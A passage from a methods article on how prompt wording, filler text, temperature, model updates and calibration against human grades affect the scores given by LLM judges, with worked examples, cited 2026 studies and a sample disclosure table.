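A role paragraph also makes the prompt longer, and extra text can affect a model whatever its content. In *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), placing French–English vocabulary statements before English test questions raised a small French model's score by 2.33 points. Random, unrelated statements raised it by 2.60. Without the random statements for comparison, the first gain would have looked like evidence that the model was using the translations.

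Filler sometimes has little effect. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), repeating legal boilerplate to a simulated investor had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth of the effect of repeating the investor's assigned persona. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026), a study of misinformation in models that answer questions about images, neutral paragraphs barely affected accuracy. None of these models was acting as a judge, so a prompt writer can't assume that filler will have either a negligible or a large effect on grades.

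Comparing the role with neutral text of the same length in the same place separates the effect of the role from the effect of adding text. Suppose the average grade is 7.0 with no extra paragraph, 6.8 with a neutral one and 6.3 with the strict role. The strict role paragraph lowers the average by 0.7, but 0.2 of that comes from adding text, leaving 0.5 for the role. In the factorial test, the prompts "without R" would all contain the neutral paragraph.

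*The Quine Test* (2026) uses 529 words about ocean currents as a neutral control, along with prose in a second style in case the mood of one passage affects the result. Such a passage would look odd in a judge prompt, and the judge might use it when grading. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), where models score how persuasive texts are, uses a longer version of the generic instructions in six wordings. This reads more naturally, but repeating an instruction might strengthen its effect. Using one control of each kind would show whether the choice affects the grades. A single impartiality sentence adds so little length that a neutral sentence such as "The text appears below" is probably enough of a control.

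### How many documents

The number of documents depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ at the usual 5% level, the test needs about

n = (2.8 × SD / δ)²

documents, where SD is the standard deviation of the effect between documents. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 95% interval, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. With an SD of 1.2, an effect of 0.3 points takes 126 documents, 0.2 takes 283 and 0.05 takes 4,516. The 200 documents in the example would therefore detect R easily, but would usually miss an effect as small as the estimate for I. A small trial run provides a rough SD to put into the formula.

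Testing many effects makes false alarms more likely. Three parts produce seven effects: three main effects, three interactions between pairs and one among all three. If none of them were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 30% (1 − 0.95⁷). The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. For seven tests, this widens the intervals for the main effects from ±0.17 to ±0.23, and both R and W remain statistically significant.

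When many effects are tested, the Bonferroni correction can hide real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the effects declared real, while Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. The screening study applies Benjamini–Hochberg to five main effects named in advance. Another option is to use the first test to generate hypotheses. *How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (2026) skips the correction in its first phase but requires effects to reappear in a larger test and with new models and data.

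### Choosing the best of many prompts

Trying several prompts can help. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), the best prompt beat the average one by 5 percentage points or more on some annotation tasks. But the highest score in a test is usually due partly to chance in which documents were sampled, so it overstates how well the prompt will do on new texts (the winner's curse).

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the average overstatement:

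(1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the spread of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between prompts, and κ is how far the highest of several random draws tends to lie above the average, in standard deviations. κ is about 1.03 for four prompts and about 1.77 for 16. If 16 prompts are equally accurate and chance gives their scores a spread of 3 percentage points, the highest-scoring prompt will look 5.3 points better than it is. If real differences also have a spread of 3 points, σ rises to 4.2 and h² is one half, so the overstatement falls to about 3.8 points.

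Repeated tuning on the same documents can make the problem worse. Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks, keeping a change whenever the score rose. When the models were scored on 16 documents, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new items. With 256 documents, it was 1 to 5 points higher. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites were improvements. The same selection happens when someone edits a judge prompt and keeps the version that scores best, though Hu and Tang didn't test judge prompts.

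Testing on held-out documents avoids the bias that comes from choosing a prompt after seeing its scores. A significance test on the documents used to choose the prompt doesn't remove this bias, because it assumes that the researcher chose the prompt before seeing the scores. In Hu and Tang's study, scoring the original and final prompts on 64 unused items removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. A final check on 105 documents is similarly imprecise. If the judge agrees with people on 80% of them, the 95% interval is about ±8 points.

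Kochelka and colleagues tuned the judge prompt with DeepSeek on the first 540 texts, then tried it on other judges. After finalizing the prompt, they graded 108 held-out texts. The table shows the weighted kappa between the judges' grades and the human scores.

| Judge | 540 tuning texts | 108 held-out texts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 5, low reasoning | 0.776 | 0.755 |
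| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 |

DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply, but the other judges did about as well as before, so the held-out texts weren't simply harder. The researchers suspect overfitting, meaning that the prompt had come to suit DeepSeek's behaviour on those 540 texts. This is plausible, though 108 texts are too few to measure the drop precisely.

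If a writer changes the prompt because of disappointing results on a held-out set, those documents become development data, and the next final check needs new ones.

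## Keeping wording from deciding the reported result

A prompt that passes these tests can still shift the grades, and the model can change. A pipeline that grades texts every week therefore needs ongoing controls, each of which fixes only some problems.

| Control | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating each prompt | chance differences between runs | the prompt's own shift |
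| Averaging several wordings | the quirks of single wordings | errors that all the wordings share |
| Correcting against human grades | a shift in the level of the grades | texts in the wrong order |
| Recording the prompt and model version | mixing grades from different judges | the judge's own errors |
| Rechecking after an update | unnoticed changes in the judge | errors that were there before |
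| Sending changed verdicts to people | cases that depend on wording | mistakes that are the same under every wording |

### Averaging over prompts and runs

Suppose a researcher writes P prompts that ask the same thing in different words and runs each one K times on a text. Each wording shifts the grade by its own amount, with a standard deviation of σ_p across wordings. Runs of a single prompt vary with a standard deviation of σ_r. The average of all the grades then has a variance of

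σ_p²/P + σ_r²/(PK)

With σ_p at 0.4 points and σ_r at 0.6, here are three ways to spend 12 calls:

| Design | Variance from prompts | Variance from runs | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 12 runs | 0.160 | 0.030 | 0.44 |
| 4 prompts, 3 runs each | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.26 |
| 12 prompts, 1 run each | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.21 |

Repeating a prompt can't remove the shift its wording causes, because every run contains that shift. If a wording makes the judge 0.4 points too harsh, more runs only estimate the harsh grade more precisely. Yagubyan's 11 votes had the same limit: they usually recovered the judge's majority verdict, but only for the prompt in use. Running twelve prompts once each is best in theory, but single runs don't show how often the judge agrees with itself on the same prompt, and twelve equivalent prompts are hard to write.

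Grading more texts doesn't help either, because a level shift affects all of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. The target was the average result over three judges and five prompts. With 2,000 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the target only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result of a single set-up. Intervals that allowed for differences between prompts and judges contained it at least 95% of the time.

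A single set-up also rewards developers who enter many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Messing estimates that with one judge and one prompt, a developer who entered 27 versions would gain 56 points by luck on Elo, the site's rating scale. Averaging over five prompts would cut the gain to 46 points, and adding two more judges would cut it to 32.

Averaging can't remove an error that the prompts share. If all four prompts in the example contain the same misleading criterion, and it lowers each grade by 0.5 points, their average will also be 0.5 points too low. The typical error is then √(0.5² + 0.07), or 0.57, and adding more rewordings with that criterion can't bring it below 0.5.

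The prompts must also give equivalent instructions, since averaging grades from a strict prompt and a neutral one mixes two standards. In Messing's test on multiple-choice questions, one of five prompts lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the replies to it hit the token cap. With that prompt excluded, wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the result. Including it and counting its cut-off replies as wrong would have raised the figure to 70%.

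The benefit of testing more wordings depends on the task. On a safety benchmark, the average effect of wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance, against 43.8% for the choice of judge, so extra calls would have been more useful for adding judges than for adding wordings. A small pilot that varies both can show which matters more.

### Agreement among judges is not agreement with people

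If several judges disagree about a text, the rubric may be unclear, and rewriting the unclear parts might improve the grades without the cost of human labels. Han and Kim tested this in *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), with three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as judges.

They broke the rubrics for three datasets into 75 clauses and had the judges apply each clause to a development set. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, then rewrote the clauses the judges disagreed on most, without seeing any human labels. As a control, the same editor rewrote an equal number of other clauses, to separate the effect of choosing disputed clauses from the effect of editing in general.

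The table shows how much the judges agree with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) and how much their combined verdict agrees with human judgments. The measure of agreement with humans is Kendall's tau for the summaries, macro F1 (an accuracy score that weights both verdicts equally) for the medical conversations, and Spearman correlation for the chat replies.

| Texts | Among judges: original | disputed clauses edited | other clauses edited | With people: original | disputed clauses edited | other clauses edited |
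|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Chat replies | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

On the summaries, editing the disputed clauses raised agreement among the judges by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Editing other clauses had almost no effect, so disagreement identified the clauses that the judges read differently. But agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim set in advance.

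On all three datasets, human agreement was also lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the other clauses. Each of these differences could be due to chance, so they are only weak evidence that the targeted edits did harm.

The likely explanation is that disagreement between judges shows that a clause has several readings, but not which one the human graders used. Suppose a rubric asks for a "relevant" summary. One judge might penalise missing facts, while another penalises only unnecessary ones. If an editor rewrites the clause to specify the first reading, the judges will agree with each other, but they will be applying the wrong standard if the human graders used the second.

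The study could have missed small benefits. On the medical conversations, the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the test cases. The editor belongs to the same model family as three of the judges, which may have made its wording easier for them to agree on. Han and Kim sensibly recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then human labels or the original grading instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

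### When stability leads to better decisions

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examines when a judge whose verdicts survive rewording is more trustworthy. Its "second-order response law" describes how a judge's verdict probabilities vary from prompt to prompt. For example, two judges might each choose answer A half the time overall. The first is equally likely to choose A or B under every prompt, while the second always chooses A under half the prompts and always chooses B under the rest. Repeating a prompt reveals the first judge's randomness, but only changing the prompt reveals that the second judge's verdict depends on wording.

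Lowering the temperature can turn a judge whose verdict varies between runs into one whose verdict is repeatable but depends entirely on the prompt. Suppose one prompt gives verdict A a 60% chance and verdict B 40%, and another prompt reverses those odds. At a temperature of zero, the judge always picks the more likely verdict, so the first prompt always produces A and the second always produces B.

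Feng and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, using 48 prompts and 40 pairs of answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced disagreement between identical runs from 35.4% to 0.6%. Their measure of dependence on the prompt, which subtracts random variation between runs, rose from 0.011 to 0.054. Without that subtraction, the measure stayed at 0.055 because the drop in randomness offset the rise. Gemma 4 31B showed a smaller change in the same direction. At a temperature of zero, it is usually better to use extra calls for new wordings than for repeats.

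The researchers connect stability with correctness by splitting a judge's error into how much its votes scatter around their average and how far that average is from the right answer. Stability reduces only the scatter, so it generally helps a judge that leans towards the right answer but makes a judge that leans towards a wrong one more consistently wrong.

Position bias complicates this. Suppose a judge votes four times on each pair of answers, twice in each order, and an answer needs at least three votes to win. The two judges below both vote for the right answer 60% of the time on average. Judge 1's rate is 60% in either order, while judge 2's is 100% when the right answer comes first and 20% when it comes second.

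| | Right answer wins | Tie | Wrong answer wins | Right answer wins if a coin settles ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 47.5% | 34.6% | 17.9% | 64.8% |
| Judge 2 | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0% | 68.0% |

Judge 2's votes vary less, and it never picks the wrong answer, but its position bias produces so many ties that it also picks the right answer less often. Whether it is the better judge depends on how the ties are handled.

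Lowering the temperature had the same effect on Qwen, raising the share of two-all ties from 19.1% to 38.8%. Wrong decisions fell by 12.8 percentage points and undecided cases rose by 14.7 points. The change in correct decisions was too small to distinguish from zero. On these estimates, the lower temperature is worthwhile if an undecided case is less than 87% as bad as a wrong decision. The researchers' more cautious analysis puts that threshold at 16.5%. A pipeline that can pass undecided cases cheaply to a person might therefore benefit, but one that must always produce a winner also needs to test how it breaks ties.

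So it is a good sign when verdicts stay the same under rewording only if those verdicts are right on cases with known answers. These results come from choices between two answers and may not apply to grades on a scale.

### Correcting a level shift

If the judge grades too high or too low on average under every prompt, human grades can correct the shared error. The simplest correction is a constant offset, for which people grade a random sample of the texts. The researcher subtracts the judge's average grade on that sample from the human average and adds the result to every grade the judge gave.

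In Sunkavalli's tests on the Brazilian essays, an offset based on ten human-graded essays lowered the judges' average RMSE from 191 points to 167, and one based on 100 essays lowered it to 160. The remaining error comes mostly from disagreement about individual essays, which an offset can't remove. For the judge that wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, the offset cut wrongful fails to 10% but raised wrongful passes from 1% to 16%.

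An offset can also make some grades worse if the judge's severity varies with the quality of the text. In this invented example, the judge is too generous to the weak text and too harsh on the strong one.

| | Weak text | Middling text | Strong text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human grade | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| Judge's grade | 4 | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| After adding 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 6 |
| After a linear correction | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

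The offset corrects the average, but the weak text is now 1.5 points too high instead of 1. A linear correction has the form

corrected grade = α + β × judge's grade

where α moves all the grades up or down and β stretches or squeezes them. Here α is −5 and β is 2. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggests that if β falls below about 0.3, the judge barely follows human opinion, and the prompt needs attention instead.

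More flexible corrections need more data. Morandi found that a small neural network beat the linear correction with 1,500 labelled examples but not with 100, though this test used an artificial judge and GPT-4 scores in place of human grades. In Sunkavalli's study, a linear correction gave an RMSE of 154. Matching the two sets of grades percentile by percentile gave 178, which was worse than a plain offset. If the error differs between kinds of text, a separate correction for each kind may work better, as in the group-wise method of *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026).

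The correction should target the number being reported. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with workers' ratings of AI answers to workplace tasks. The workers rated 61.1% of the answers usable without edits (at least 7 out of 9), while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Correcting the average score removed nearly all the error in the average, but the share of corrected scores at or above 7 was still typically off by 10.7 percentage points, because the correction squeezed the scores together and left too few above the cut-off. Directly correcting the probability that an answer was usable reduced the error in that share to at most 0.1 points. A constant estimate that ignored the judge's scores did about as well, so an accurate overall percentage doesn't show that the judge can tell good answers from bad.

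The correction for a pass rate can be a simple subtraction, like the one in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). If a judge passes 70% of 2,000 essays, and it passes 8 percentage points more than people do on a random sample of those essays, the corrected rate is 62%.

### Recording versions and rechecking after updates

A correction is valid only for the prompt and model used to calculate it, so each grade should be labeled with both. *ROSE* (2026), a metric for AI-written database queries, includes the judge model and its release month in the name of every score. A new judge model replaces the old one only if it agrees better with experts on all four of the metric's measures, and earlier scores keep their old label.

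The prompt should have a version number too, and even a one-word edit should change it. The record should also include the temperature, reasoning budget, token cap and how the software sends requests. Han and Kim found that one of Google's settings for enforcing an output format worked in all 20 test calls sent individually and in none of the 20 sent as a batch.

Fixing the model version prevents unplanned changes only while the provider keeps that version available. One of the Claude models in Sunkavalli's study became unavailable partway through. When a model is withdrawn, the user needs a set of texts that both the old and new judges have graded. Because these texts don't change, a shift in their grades must come from the judge. The same check helps when a system's scores fall and it is unclear whether the system got worse or the judge got stricter.

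Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, describe three kinds of change that call for different responses.

| What changes | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Level | the average moves but the order holds | calculate a new correction |
| Order | texts change places more than they do on a rerun | regrade the old texts with the new judge |
| Resolution | most texts get the same grade | don't use the new judge |

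Three model updates were tested on proposals for machine-learning research. Moving from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mainly raised the grades, by about a third of a standard deviation. After the move from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2, 93% of the proposals received one identical score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. The new Mistral model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so reading its explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores, which shows that a prompt that works with one version can fail with the next.

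Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 calls before switching. Fewer may be enough to detect only a shift in the overall level of grades. Sunkavalli found that regrading 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of five updates, while the smallest shift, 19 points out of 1,000, needed about 100 essays. The texts used in the check should resemble the ones the judge normally grades. A new Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on a specially built set but only 0.11 stricter on a broader sample, where the difference could have been due to chance.

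### Sending unstable cases to people

Cases where equivalent prompts produce different verdicts are a good use of human graders' time, because the choice of wording would otherwise decide the result.

Reviewing only the essays on which the prompts disagree won't catch mistakes that the judge makes under every wording. Suppose four prompts give the same verdict on 880 of 1,000 essays and split on the other 120. People review the 120, plus a random 50 of the 880. If the judge is wrong on five of those 50, it is probably wrong on about 88 of the 880, though a sample this small gives only a rough estimate. Without the random sample, the pipeline would appear to have no errors left once people had reviewed the 120.

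The offset should be calculated from the grades of a random sample of all the essays, not just the 120 split cases. Essays near the pass mark are more likely to pass under one prompt and fail under another, and the judge's error on them may not be typical.

### Searching for a prompt automatically

Software can search for a better prompt by having a model propose rewordings, testing each one and keeping the best. This saves work, but it also speeds up the overfitting that Hu and Tang measured, because a program can try hundreds of prompts on the same documents.

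The search may also improve the wrong thing. A search that rewards agreement among judges could repeat Han and Kim's result many times. Even human labels can mislead if the score computed from them doesn't match the purpose. When Lyu and Thompson picked the judge set-up that best ranked pairs of answers, its estimate of the share of acceptable answers was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Picking the set-up that best estimated that share cut the error to 5.8 points and barely harmed the ranking. They chose among existing set-ups, but the same choice of target arises in an automatic search.

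An optimiser may also change the standard, for example by dropping a criterion that lowers its score. Letting the search change only the text around the rubric limits this risk. A person should still read the winning prompt, test it on documents the search never used, and test it again when the model changes.

### What to disclose

Lyu and Thompson propose a reporting standard for scores from model judges. It includes naming the quantity of interest before choosing a judge, reporting the level and spread of scores as well as their order, comparing the judge with simple baselines, and confirming results on data not used for tuning. A report that also covers wording might look like this invented example.

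| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Quantity reported | average grade of 1,000 essays, from 1 to 10 |
| Judge | Example Model 2.1, November 2026 release, temperature 0.7, default reasoning |
| Prompt | version 3, full text in the appendix; no role or impartiality instruction |
| Length | explanation of up to 100 words before the grade; cap of 4,000 tokens; 3 cut-off replies rerun |
| Wordings and runs | four equivalent wordings, three runs each |
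| Average by wording | 5.9, 6.0, 6.2 and 6.3; overall 6.1 |
| Same pass-or-fail verdict | 94% on an identical rerun, 90% after rewording |
| Human reference | two teachers graded 100 random essays; their average was 0.4 points above the judge's |
| Corrected result | 6.5, with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 6.8 |
| Error on 100 held-out essays | 0.9 points after correction; 1.4 if every essay gets the average grade |
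| Prompt selection | six prompts tried on 200 other essays |
| Human review | 120 essays whose pass-or-fail verdict differed between wordings; these decisions don't affect the average |
| Changes during grading | none; 40 fixed essays regraded at the end, average change 0.1 points |
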